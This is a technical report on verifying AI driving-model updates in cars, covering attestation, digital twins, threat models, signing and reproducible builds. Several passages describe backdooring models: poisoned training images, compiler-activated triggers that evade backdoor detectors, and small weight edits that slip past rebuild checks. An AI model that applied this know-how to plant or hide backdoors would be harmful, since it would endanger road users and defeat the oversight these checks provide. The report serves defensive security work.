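# Attestation of AI driving models and over-the-air vehicle updates, and their comparison with digital twins

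## What has to be checked when a car's driving software changes

Carmakers change the software of cars long after selling them. An over-the-air (OTA) update sends new software, model weights or settings to a vehicle over a wireless network. In a car that does some or all of its own driving, the update may replace the neural network that detects pedestrians or picks the path. The maker can first test the new version on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car. After releasing the update, it can ask each car for attestation, which is authenticated evidence from a device about what software or model it holds or runs. The hope is that if the twin passed its tests and the car provably holds the same version, the car will drive as the twin did. Both conditions need separate checks, and the conclusion follows only if the twin was an accurate copy of the car.

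### The computers and the driving model

Most functions of a car depend on an electronic control unit (ECU), a computer that may be as small as a brake controller or as large as the machine that runs the driving model. The most advanced cars may carry more than 100 ECUs, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026). Most are tiny, and the typical ECU chip has less than ten megabytes of built-in memory and a clock speed in megahertz, according to *Automotive Software Attestation* (Kaster, 2024). Such a chip also has to start quickly, usually within 50 to 100 milliseconds (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026, *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*). The limited hardware and short startup time restrict how thoroughly an ECU can check its own software.

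Older designs added an ECU for each new function, but newer ones gather the work into fewer, more powerful computers. In the layout that Dafoe and colleagues describe, the ECUs in one part of the car share a data line, the CAN bus, under a zone controller. The zone controllers exchange data over Ethernet with one another and with a main controller, which makes the high-level decisions and sends commands back down.

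A driving model is a trained neural network that does perception, prediction, planning or the whole driving task. It needs far more memory and computing power than a brake controller has, so it runs on one of the car's large computers. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) follows the usual division of a self-driving car's work. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the surroundings, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a trajectory, and control software operates the steering, brakes and accelerator. Different teams or suppliers may write each part, but the parts depend on one another. Bhattacharjee and Shi point out that a new network for classifying pedestrians can alter when messages reach the planner, and therefore the car's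 path, even if the planner's own software stays the same.

### What one release contains

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are useless on their own. A release consists of several files, or artefacts: the compiled weights, the code around them, calibration data, maps and driving policies.

Some of that code does pre-processing, which turns a camera's output into the array of numbers that the network takes in. Post-processing turns the network's output into something the planner can use, such as a box around each pedestrian. Small differences in these steps can make the results worse. *SysNoise* (2023) compared more than 20 networks under their training conditions and under slightly different ones, with changes to the image decoder, the resizing method, the numerical precision or the rounding convention for the boxes. Results fell by up to 9.97% in image classification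 and 10.67% in object detection. The tests used general vision benchmarks, not driving systems. Where only the decoder or the resizing changed, the weights were identical, so a check of the weights alone would have missed the problem.

Calibration data record, among other things, where each camera sits and which way it points. *NCGR* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why some detectors depend on these data. A network such as BEVFormer, which builds a bird's-eye view of the scene, starts from points in the space around the car, calculates where each point should appear in each camera image, and reads the image there. If the camera position is wrong, it reads the wrong part of the image. When Pan and colleagues altered the positions of five cameras in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, BEVFormer scored 28.00% on the collection's overall detection measure and their corrected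 version scored 39.69%. The two perform about equally well when the calibration is right.

The size of the effect varies with the model. In *MapLightning* (2026), a network that uses calibration to draw road maps from camera images scored 26.7 points of mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy. Its score fell to 12.8 under the largest errors in camera angle and to 7.5 under the largest errors in position. The paper's own network does not use camera positions and stayed at 35.3. The simulated errors were deliberately large, worse than one would expect from a slightly outdated calibration file. But the results mean that a maker who swaps one model for another may also change which other files have to be exactly right. No two cameras sit at precisely the same angle, so part of the calibration data is specific to each car and cannot match a single value for the whole fleet.

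A new planner may also need road features that the car's old map does not contain, or send messages in a format that the braking system cannot read. Bhattacharjee and Shi therefore recommend co-versioning, which ties all the interdependent artefacts to one release and installs them as one transaction. The car works out which set fits its hardware, verifies the signatures, checks power and storage, and runs quick tests of interfaces, delays and model accuracy. The new release goes live only if everything passes; otherwise the car stays with the previous version or returns to it. The set has to be checked as a whole because artefacts that are each genuine may never have been tested together.

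### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A manufacturer can check whether a file in a car matches the file at the factory by comparing their hashes, so the car doesn't have to send back the whole file. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, or 32 bytes. There are 2^800,000,000 possible files of 100 MB and only 2^256 hashes, so some different files must have the same hash, and the check relies on such files being hard to find. A mismatch doesn't show how much the files differ, because flipping one bit in an unimportant weight and replacing the entire network both cause one.

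An attacker who replaces a file can replace the hash sent with it, so the car must also check who approved the file. A digital signature makes this possible with a pair of keys. The maker uses a secret private key to compute a value from the file's hash, and any car with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. The signature doesn't show whether the approval was wise. A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that only holders of a shared secret key can compute. It takes much less computation than a signature, but anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Cars use both methods. Kaster explains that signatures suit new software, which arrives rarely and while the car is idle, but that a brake or steering controller can't verify a signature quickly enough at every start.

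These checks are of little use if malicious software can read the keys or fake the calculation. Many automotive chips therefore contain a hardware security module, a separate core with protected memory that the main core cannot reach. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system, serves a similar purpose. In Arm's TrustZone, a widely available TEE, the ordinary operating system cannot read the isolated memory, but protected code can read both isolated and ordinary memory.

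The root of trust is the hardware or fixed code that every later check assumes to be trustworthy. A typical example is the first instructions that a chip executes, which are stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Nothing in the device runs before them to check them, so someone outside, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them.

### How attestation works

The two main parties in attestation are the prover, the device that gives the evidence, and the verifier, the party that checks it. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which calls the prover the "Attester".

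A protected part of the prover measures the software, typically by hashing it, authenticates the measurement with a key that the rest of the device cannot reach, and sends it to the verifier. The verifier checks that the evidence comes from the right device, then compares the measurement with a reference value, the known-good fingerprint for that software. Birkholz and colleagues add a further role, the relying party, which acts on the result of these checks, such as a robotaxi operator that keeps a car in the depot after a failed check.

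A match is therefore reliable only if the maker has vouched correctly for the hardware that signs the evidence and someone has supplied the right reference value. If the reference value is the hash of a faulty build, every car with that build will pass. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition, where attestation can find a system in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

### Two kinds of digital twin

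A digital twin is one possible source of the reference value. In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a 2025 report from the US standards institute NIST, Voas, Mell and colleagues found several definitions of the term and no agreement on one. For cars, the useful definition is a narrow one, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle that is kept in step with the real one. In *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins*, Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues distinguish a twin from a design model, which represents a product as it could be, whereas a twin represents the product as built and operating in the real world, and receives data from it.

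Even within that sense people build two very different things under one name.

One kind of digital twin is a record. *Towards Digital Twins for the Description of Automotive Software Systems* (Blech, 2020) presents models that list a car's ECUs, the links between them, the software components and where each component runs. Such a twin can also record which ECUs have been replaced and the history of updates, but it does not model roads or physics. Kaster's twin is also a record, and keeps a copy of the software the car is meant to hold. The maker uses that copy to derive a single fingerprint for the whole vehicle, which Kaster calls a digital shadow.

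The other kind simulates behaviour. Pikner and colleagues built one for iseAuto, a self-driving shuttle at Tallinn University of Technology. It reproduces the shuttle's shape and sensors and the area where it drives. The driving software processes artificial sensor data from the simulator as if they came from the street, and its commands move the virtual shuttle.

Saying that a car "matches its twin" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the car's software is the same as the software listed in a record, or that the car and a simulation respond alike to the same situation. The second is much harder to establish and is always a matter of degree. A maker may well use both kinds of twin, and has to keep both up to date. If a garage replaces an ECU without reporting it, for example, the record will be wrong and the next accurate measurement will look like tampering.

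### Three questions

When people call an update "verified", they tend to conflate whether the file in the car is the one the maker validated, whether the car is running that file, and whether the software behaves on the road as it did in validation.

A car can have the right file in storage while running different software. Its computers execute software from working memory, whose contents may differ from what is in storage. Dafoe and colleagues describe a system that restores the good version in an ECU's storage after malicious software has taken over, while the car is driving. The ECU keeps executing the malicious code until it restarts, and restarting a brake controller in traffic is dangerous. Until the restart, a hash of the stored file would match the good version. The same gap can appear without an attack, since many cars write an update to a spare storage area while the old version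 keeps running. An attack can also divert a running program that started from the right file, without changing that file, and *GrandDetAuto* (2019) separates attestation of the program file from attestation of its execution.

Running the right software also does not guarantee the right behaviour. Bhattacharjee and Shi recount that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 robotaxis in 2025 because their software could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates, and some of the taxis had hit such objects at low speed. The software was Waymo's own, so flawless attestation from every taxi would have confirmed that the faulty version was in place.

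### An invented update

In a hypothetical example, a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector, a 100 MB network with 100 million one-byte weights. The car comes in two hardware variants whose computers need different compiled files, so one training run produces two files with different hashes, each correct only for its own variant. If a car received the file for the other variant, the file would be intact and its signature would verify, but it would be the wrong file for that car. The reference value therefore has to identify the hardware variant as well as the release.

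The invented update passes through these steps:

1. The maker trains the detector, compiles it for each variant, records which data and code went into it, and signs the release with everything that belongs to it.
2. Engineers run the compiled files on a twin that simulates the car, and keep the hashes of exactly the files that passed.
3. Each car downloads the set for its own variant, checks that it is genuine and newer than the installed one, and installs it as a whole.
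4. After a restart, the car's computers measure their software and send authenticated evidence to the verifier.
5. The large computer loads the 100 MB of weights, and the maker may want separate evidence that this network, and no other, produces the detections.
6. The verifier compares the car's fingerprint with the one from the twin that records its software.
7. The car meets real pedestrians, and the maker compares its behaviour with what the simulation predicted.

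## Who could alter a driving model or update, and where

Someone could alter a driving model at any step between training it and running it on the road. A threat model describes what an attacker would have to control at each step, what they could then change, and which defence should reveal the change. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) sorts the exposed parts into cloud infrastructure (including training pipelines and update mechanisms), the vehicle's own systems, and outside suppliers. The table below divides them more finely, in roughly the order an update passes through them. The digital twin comes last because anyone who can alter it can alter the standard by which the maker judges the car.

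| Point of attack | What the attacker must control | What could change | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and third-party models | Part of a dataset that the maker trains on, or a ready-made model that it builds on | The network's weights, which may gain a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger) | Records of where data and models came from; tests on a twin that simulates the car |
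| Source code and libraries | A developer's account, or a package that the maker's code uses | Pre-processing, post-processing or other code around the network | Code review, a list of all components, twin tests |
| Build and signing servers | The machine that compiles the release, or the use of the signing key | The compiled files; with the key, any file at all | A second, independent build; comparison of the signed file with the file that passed the tests |
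| Update server | The server, or an account that can start a rollout | Which release each car receives, perhaps an old or unsuitable one | The car's own checks of signature, version and hardware variant |
| Network | A connection between the server and the car | Files and messages in transit, and when they arrive | Signatures, and proof that a message is recent |
| The car's buses and diagnostic port | One ECU, or a device with a connection to the wiring | Commands to other ECUs; also software and settings, if the port allows it | MACs on messages, against false commands; attestation, against altered software |
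| Physical access | The car or one of its parts, for minutes or for days | Memory contents, whole ECUs, camera positions, secret keys | Measurement at startup, and comparison with the twin's record |
| Digital twin | The record of the car's software, or the simulator and its results | The reference value, or the evidence that a release is safe | Signed test results, a separately held copy of the record, comparison with real driving |

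An attack near the top of the table can reach more cars than one near the bottom, and later checks are less likely to expose it. Suppose someone slips misleading images into the training data of the invented pedestrian detector, so that it overlooks people wearing a certain pattern. Both compiled files contain the flaw, and every car passes attestation because it holds the release the maker approved. Only a test of the detector's behaviour that happened to include the pattern could expose the flaw.

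If someone alters the finished 100 MB file on its way to a car, the signature check fails and the car rejects the update. An attacker inside the company could swap the file after the digital twin tests but before signing. The signature would then be valid, and the maker would notice the swap only by comparing the hash of the signed file with the hash of the file that passed the tests.

Some attacks change no files. The CAN bus, which Bosch introduced in 1986, delivers each message to all the ECUs on the line and does not authenticate the sender, as Wu, Fung and colleagues explain in *Securing automotive data flow*. An intruder on the bus can therefore send a false brake command without altering the car's software, so the car would still pass attestation.

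### Attacks from outside the company

In the best-known attack on a car, a 2015 demonstration, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek entered a Jeep Cherokee remotely through its infotainment system and disabled the accelerator, as Gordon (2025) recounts in *No free rides*. They could also interfere with the steering and brakes, according to New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. Fiat Chrysler then announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install corrected software, the Turkish outlet TRT Haber reports.

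Miller and Valasek showed that a remote intruder could get from that car's entertainment system to its controls. The 1.4 million figure counts the vehicles the company decided to repair, presumably because they shared the weakness, not vehicles that anyone attacked.

An intruder who took the same route into a car with a driving model could send false commands over the bus or change the software stored on the driving computer. Measurement at startup should detect the changed software but not the false commands.

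Some later attacks started outside the car. In 2024 researchers found a flaw in Starlink, Subaru's service for connected cars. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker needed only a licence plate or a detail such as the owner's last name or email address to control vehicles' remote functions in several countries and read a year of precise location data. Subaru fixed the flaw quickly. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (De Vincenzi, Pesé and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sam Curry's team showed in the same year that it could operate functions of Kia cars knowing only the licence plate. The cars were carrying out commands of a kind their makers had designed them to accept, so a check of their software would have found nothing wrong.

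De Vincenzi and colleagues also asked 22 industry specialists which weaknesses worried them, and 11 answered. They gave insecure programming interfaces, the points at which one program accepts requests from another, a median criticality rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. With so few answers, this rating is only a hint of professional opinion, and it does not measure risk.

An update server is a more valuable target than a service that unlocks doors. Wu and colleagues warn that a compromised cloud service could start an update that reaches safety-critical ECUs. If the maker keeps its signing key on the update server, an intruder there can sign any file and send it to the cars as a genuine update. If the key is kept elsewhere, the intruder can still withhold releases or send genuine ones to the wrong cars, but cannot make the cars accept a new file.

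Criminals already exploit the car's internal wiring. After thieves stole the Toyota RAV4 of Ian Tabor, an automotive security consultant, he and Ken Tindell of Canis Labs worked out the method and published the details in 2023. Saarinen writes in *Let's fix our smart and vulnerable vehicles* that a thief who reaches the CAN bus from outside the locked car can start the engine without a key in a couple of minutes. The thieves' device contains about $15 worth of parts and sells for up to $8,800. Tindell's permanent remedy is to encrypt and authenticate CAN messages so that an ECU ignores commands from unknown senders.

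Mechanics use the diagnostic port every day for legitimate access to cars, so an attacker can target the workshop instead of the car. The University of Skövde's *Major gaps in cybersecurity at auto workshops* reports that knowledge of cybersecurity in workshops is still low.

Brief physical access may also be enough to take over a car's telematics unit, which connects the car to the phone network. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the University of Birmingham and the security firm Fuzzware tested 26 phones and cellular modules and found that a malicious SIM card can make the device it sits in run an attacker's commands. On the modules built into telematics units, this is enough to take over the whole device. Whether the attacker could then reach the driving computer depends on how well the carmaker has separated it from the telematics unit.

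### Employees, suppliers and the manufacturer

A person who labels training images, maintains the build server or operates the signing key already has the access that an outsider would have to steal. The usual defence is to divide the work. Whoever builds a release cannot sign it, two people must approve each signature, and each use of the key leaves a record that neither of them can delete. These controls hinder a single dishonest employee, but they do not help if the people who approve releases collude, or if they unknowingly approve something that a colleague corrupted months earlier.

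Suppliers add to the number of people who could alter a driving model or update. De Vincenzi and colleagues describe how carmakers combine hardware and software from several tiers of companies, often with different security standards. A lapse at one supplier can expose the carmaker's own systems. In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data for around 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online. New Atlas traces the exposure to poorly protected cloud credentials at an outside vendor. The credentials gave access to data about the cars, but there was no sign that anyone could use them to change the cars' software. Poor protection of an account that can start an update rollout would be far more serious.

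The manufacturer is the hardest adversary to guard against, because it holds the signing key, runs the update server, owns the twin and supplies the reference values. If it releases a harmful change, whether deliberately or because a government compels it to, the signature will be valid and every fingerprint will match. A transport operator or public authority that distrusts the manufacturer therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as its own tests of each release or reference values checked by an independent laboratory. Even then, the manufacturer may be able to send commands that involve no new software.

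In 2025, the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter ran security tests on electric buses, focusing on those made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. According to Digital Trends, Ruter found that one bus's battery and power management system could be accessed remotely over a mobile network, and inferred that the manufacturer could, in theory, disable the bus from a distance. This is not evidence that Yutong had interfered with a bus or intended to.

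The report nevertheless prompted inquiries in Denmark and the United Kingdom, where the Department for Transport worked with the National Cyber Security Centre. Experts quoted by Digital Trends caution that the problem is not limited to one company or country. A maker that can repair a vehicle's power system over the air can usually also break it, so the debate has shifted to whose software governments should allow on their roads.

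### How many weaknesses researchers have found

Demonstrations like these show what a skilled team achieved against one product. Other researchers have tried to find out where weaknesses are common.

Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* describes the largest recent study of this kind covered here, which Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron, Magnus Almgren, Jennifer Horkoff and Christian Berger, of the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, published in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026. The researchers collected automotive entries for January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws, and checked them against other sources. This gave them 413 vulnerabilities, which they sorted by the software affected, the severity and the stage of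 development at which the flaw arose.

The largest group, 36.2%, concerned external applications: phone apps, websites and cloud services connected to cars. Software inside the vehicle, such as GPS and keyless entry, came second at 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The external share was nearly three times as large as in research covering 2010 to 2019. To check whether this was merely due to different classification methods, Basu and colleagues also applied the older method to the newer records, and the external share still rose, TRT Haber reports.

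The result is relevant to the upper half of the threat table because cloud services now deliver updates and hold the accounts that control them. But a category's share of flaws can grow because flaws elsewhere became rarer, or because more people looked for flaws in apps. The percentages also don't separate out the servers that build, sign or deliver driving software. Many of the external flaws were of kinds common on ordinary websites, and these may expose a driver's data without letting anyone alter an update.

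In a separate part of the study, the team ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or to produce it. The scans found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code that programmers include instead of writing every function themselves). Some libraries appeared in several projects, so a single flaw could reach several products. The team acknowledges that 20 projects may not represent the industry, and that both the scanners and their own manual sorting can err.

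*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) examines three open-source driving software projects: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu; Autoware, which academic researchers use widely; and openpilot, a driver-assistance system that the firm comma.ai maintains. It uses static analysis, in which a tool searches source code for risky patterns without running the code.

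Semgrep found 71 weaknesses in Apollo's code, 57 in openpilot's and 7 in the Autoware core. The most common type, with 34 cases, could let outside input become an operating system command. Two other tools, used to check Apollo's libraries, listed 1,532 components and found known vulnerabilities in 84 of them, ten of them critical. They also found three vulnerabilities in openpilot and none in the Autoware core.

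These numbers depend heavily on the tool. Semgrep reported 71 weaknesses in Apollo, while two simpler scanners reported 725 (604 in C and C++ files and 121 in Python files). The paper's summary also wrongly lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot, where 481 were analysed. That figure is probably a count of findings, since the column for individual weaknesses contains the same number. Autoware's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Semgrep reported no vulnerable libraries there without having scanned any.

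The location of a flaw matters as much as the number of flaws. The critical examples that Haque and colleagues list for Apollo are in *ejs* and *loader-utils*, two JavaScript packages, whereas Apollo's driving code is mainly in C++ and Python. Packages like these two usually belong to web interfaces and developers' tools. A flaw there might help an attacker get into a build server, but it is unlikely to be in the code that detects pedestrians. Semgrep is meant to make this distinction by marking whether a project's own code uses the vulnerable library.

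Scanners of this kind look for accidental flaws, but an attacker may also publish a package that is malicious from the start. Haque and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 4,669 malicious files in PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They also cite a catalogue of 107 ways to attack a software supply chain, linked to 94 real incidents. Until someone discovers the deception, a maker that downloads such a package has no known vulnerability to look up, so it needs records of where each component came from.

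### From a listed flaw to a working attack

A listed vulnerability matters only if the faulty code is in the product and switched on, an attacker can reach it, and no other defence blocks the attack. According to TRT Haber, only 17 of the automotive flaws from the period that Basu and colleagues studied appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Centrum.cz notes that the study did not demonstrate a takeover of brakes or other driving functions, and Basu stressed that finding a flaw does not mean that anyone can exploit it remotely. For instance, one documented flaw in a Škoda infotainment system lets someone on the car's Wi-Fi crash that system under certain conditions.

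Public catalogues, however, contain only flaws that somebody has found and reported. The low number of known exploits is reassuring about the past, but it is weak evidence that no attacker has found a flaw and kept it secret.

Totals from different counts are also hard to compare. *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security firm PCA Cyber Security counted 345 automotive vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, while Basu and colleagues found 413 for a 33-month period. PCA classed 161 of its 345 as high severity, up from 75 in the first quarter. Its definition of high severity includes both flaws that expose personal data and flaws that give control of major vehicle functions. Much of the difference between the two totals may come from what each team decided to include, so the totals alone do not show that cars have become many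 times more vulnerable.

Simon, Hammi and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems*, scanned the operating systems of current cars for known vulnerabilities and tried to exploit some of those they found. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) reports 1,203 for the tested version of Automotive Grade Linux, 56 for QNX Neutrino, which has a security certification, and eight for Eclipse S-CORE, a smaller system designed for safety. The counts differ partly because some systems include more software and partly because some have been examined by more researchers.

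The team then built two working attacks. One targeted SOME/IP, a protocol that programs in a car use to find each other's services. It took a service offline on Red Hat's AutoSD and on Tesla's software, but failed on Android Automotive, probably because that system varies the port numbers the attack relied on. The severity score was the same for all three platforms. Simon and colleagues ran these tests on a lab bench, in software containers that reproduce a platform's files, packages and settings but leave out the maker's own kernel, firmware and hardware protections, so an attack that succeeded there might still fail in a car.

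## Recording a model's origin and signing the release

Before a trained model runs in a car, the maker stores its weights in fewer bits, compiles them for a particular chip, packs the result with the rest of the release and signs the package. Each step produces a new file with a new hash, and a signature on one file does not cover the next. To trace the file in a car back to its training run, the maker needs a record of every step in between.

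### From training run to compiled file

A record of a model's origin starts with the training data. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (Weiß, Navalgund and colleagues, 2025) describes a research pipeline that gives each dataset a version, labels and splits the images, trains and evaluates the network, and stores approved weights in a registry with their version, accuracy and suitable hardware. A fuller record would add the training code, the settings, any pretrained model that the training started from, and the hashes of the dataset and the finished weights. The weights don't contain a readable list of the training images, so if the maker of the invented pedestrian detector learns a year later that one batch of images was corrupt, it will need this record to find the releases that used the batch.

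After training, the hypothetical detector has 100 million weights of four bytes each, or 400 MB in total. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, and using one byte per weight reduces the total to 100 MB. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the software picks a step size for each group of weights and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 41 steps, and the car calculates with 0.41. With a step of 0.0103, it becomes 40 steps, or 0.412. Some methods choose the step size by running sample inputs through the network. Engineers call these inputs calibration data, but they are unrelated to camera positions. The same trained weights can therefore produce many different quantised files.

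Compilation turns the quantised network into a program for one type of chip. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains that the company's compiler, TensorRT, times several ways of computing each layer on the chip itself and keeps the fastest. The resulting file, called an engine, normally runs only on the type of device used to compile it. TensorRT can build more widely compatible engines for some chips, but according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*, this option does not work on DRIVE OS, the company's operating system for cars.

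### Different files without an attack

The compiled files for the invented car's two hardware variants have different hashes, and neither matches the hash of the trained weights. If the engineers test only the first variant's file, every car of the second variant will run an untested file.

The same thing can happen within one variant. Suppose the test team compiles the detector and the release server later compiles it again from the same weights. Other work on the chip, or a small change in its clock speed, can change which method comes out fastest. NVIDIA warns that repeated builds typically do not give bit-identical results. The tested and released files would then have different hashes, although both are legitimate builds. The simplest remedy is to compile once for each variant, then test and ship that file.

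TensorRT can also build an engine without most of its weights. The receiving computer then adds them at first launch and saves the complete file, so a carmaker using this feature would have to work out that file's expected hash in advance.

Two builds of one model usually behave almost identically. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three image classifiers before and after compilation, using three compilers and two kinds of processor. On 100 random test images, the outputs differed by less than a millionth and the predicted labels always matched. The team then looked for inputs on which a model was almost undecided between two labels. For 31 of the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, it found inputs whose label changed after compilation. The result does not mean that compiled detectors often fail,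 because the team searched for these inputs deliberately, but a maker who tests only the uncompiled weights has tested a slightly different model from the one in the car.

### Signing the whole release

Packaging combines the compiled detector with the rest of the release, and the signature has to cover the entire package. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through the templates and metadata that accompany a model. Publishers often leave these unsigned, but the attack fails if the publisher signs the entire package and the recipient verifies it before use.

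The table compares four kinds of record that can accompany a release: a model signature in the OMS format, build provenance under the SLSA framework, step records in the in-toto format, and a bill of materials.

| Record | What the signature covers | Who signs | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature (OMS) | A list of the release's files and their hashes | The publisher of the model | Whether these are the files the publisher approved |
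| Build provenance (SLSA) | A statement of how a file came about | The build platform | Which process made the file, and from which inputs |
| Step records (in-toto) | One statement for each step | Whoever carried out the step | Whether the expected parties carried out the expected steps |
| Bill of materials | A list of components, if anyone signs it | Usually the software's producer | What the producer lists as the contents |

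The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, announced OMS in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher signs one list of hashes and keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. The list can cover weights, settings and datasets. In the invented release, each hardware variant would get its own list, with a settings file that names the variant. Recording details such as training data sources and the hardware used was still only planned when the specification came out, so a valid OMS signature need not reveal anything about how the model was made.

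Such signatures are still needed when the download server is secure. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a server's protections end once someone copies a file to a mirror, a company proxy or an offline network. A driving model may pass from a supplier to the carmaker and on to an update server, and a signature stays valid at each stop.

OMS works with a company's own keys and certificates or with Sigstore, a signing system that avoids long-lived keys. With Sigstore, a developer or build service logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how the signature is then added to a public log, where anyone can check who signed. A carmaker that does not want to reveal its releases can run a private version.

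### Build provenance and bills of materials

A publisher's signature does not show how the publisher made the file. *Build*, from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), sets out three levels of protection for the build process. At level 1, a record of the build exists, but anyone could forge it. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, so later changes to the file can be detected. At level 3, the platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and hides the signing key from the build steps, so a developer who controls a build script still cannot sign a false record.

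In-toto extends this to a chain of steps. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) outlines the format, in which each statement lists one or more files, a type of claim and the claim itself. For the invented detector, one statement would record the hash of the quantised file and the trained weights it came from. The next would record the hash of a compiled file, the quantised file it came from, the compiler version and the chip. A verifier checks that the output of each step is the input of the next. If the chain includes the twin tests, the verifier can also detect whether someone swapped a file between testing and signing.

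A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components. It is used mainly after release, when researchers find a flaw in a library and the maker needs to look up which cars contain it. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. CycloneDX has a version for machine learning, the ML-BOM, that also lists models. *Agentic process evidence* notes that such a list can name a model but does not record the process that produced a change.

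The SBOM may also be wrong. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) describes how an attacker could manipulate the program that generates an SBOM so that the SBOM shows a different version of a vulnerable library, which would hide the flaw from the user. Signing the SBOM afterwards would only preserve the false entry. SBOMs can also be incomplete without any tampering. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) summarises an industry meeting in March 2025 where participants doubted the accuracy of SBOMs and found it hard to produce them for embedded products more than a dozen years old, as many cars on the road are.

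### Rebuilding a model to check it

All these records depend on the honesty of whoever signs them. A reproducible build lets an outsider check the result by repeating the build from the same inputs and comparing the bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that developers of the Debian operating system have made over 96% of its packages reproducible in continuous tests. Much of the developers' work was removing incidental differences such as timestamps and folder names.

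In a trained model, the differences are in the weights themselves. Computers round after each calculation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Training adds huge numbers of values on many processors at once, often in a varying order, and small differences can grow from one training step to the next. A maker can fix the order and the random numbers, which usually slows training, but an outsider would still need the data and comparable hardware to reproduce the weights. It is more realistic to accept the trained weights as a starting point and reproduce the steps that follow.

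Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could reproduce quantised language models from published information. None of the 198 popular Hugging Face collections they examined recorded enough about the build environment for an outsider to repeat the quantisation from the record alone, although the original weights and calibration data were in principle available for up to 148. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four well-documented collections. Using only the information on the models' web pages, they reproduced one exactly. Once they added the precision of each part of the network and one compiler setting, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor.

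The setting determines whether a processor calculates a × b + c with one rounding or two. When Liu and Tsai made all the computers round twice, the outputs in their main comparison matched across two processor types, and the model's quality did not measurably change. The calibration statistics were harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed them from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new ones changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers. A publisher therefore has to supply the original statistics and record their hash.

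These experiments used ordinary processors and did not cover compilers for car chips. TensorRT's timing tests are another obstacle. NVIDIA partly addresses this with a file that records which method the compiler chose for each layer and can force the same choices next time. A maker would still have to test whether the complete engine comes out identical.

Requiring a rebuilt file to match the original exactly exposes tampering that can be missed if the file only has to be close. In Liu and Tsai's tests, honest rebuilds of one model differed in about 0.2% of its weights, mostly by very little, and a statistical check could detect random tampering that affected more than a similar share. But they also made a few deliberate changes, each too small for the check to detect, that caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same approach worked on a second prompt and failed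 on a third.

Rebuilding only a random sample has a similar weakness. If an attacker alters m of N blocks and a checker rebuilds k of the N at random, the chance of catching the change is 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. The invented 100 MB detector can be split into 390,625 blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, rebuilding about 3% of the file would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only one block were altered, the checker would have to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance.

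### When every signature is valid

None of these methods detects a model that was harmful before the first signature. For the invented detector with poisoned training images, the build platform would accurately record each step, and a rebuild would reproduce the flaw exactly. Chen and colleagues showed that even testing the trained weights may miss such a flaw. They prepared models that behaved normally and passed four backdoor detectors, but responded to a hidden trigger after an official, unmodified compiler processed them. If the flaw were discovered later, the maker could still use the records to trace the poisoned data to every affected release.

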